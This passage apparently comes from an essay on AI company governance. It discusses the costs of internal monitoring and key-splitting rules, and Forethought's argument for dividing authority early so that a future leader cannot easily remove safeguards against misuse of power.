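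The loss of trust is harder to estimate. Researchers who joined a small company of friends may take the new rules as an accusation, and Langevoort's warning about heavy monitoring applies here too. The rules will probably cause less resentment if they bind the chief executive as well as the engineers. Outsiders who hold part of a key could also leak information, take a bribe or block a legitimate release to win an argument.

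Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It expects some to last, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, because a leader can't remove them alone. It thinks the others will be harder to remove if they work efficiently and people understand the reasons for them. This is an argument for splitting authority early, before the founders have a plan that the split would obstruct. A founder who later wanted to end the arrangement would need the agreement of the people who share that authority, and they would ask for a reason.
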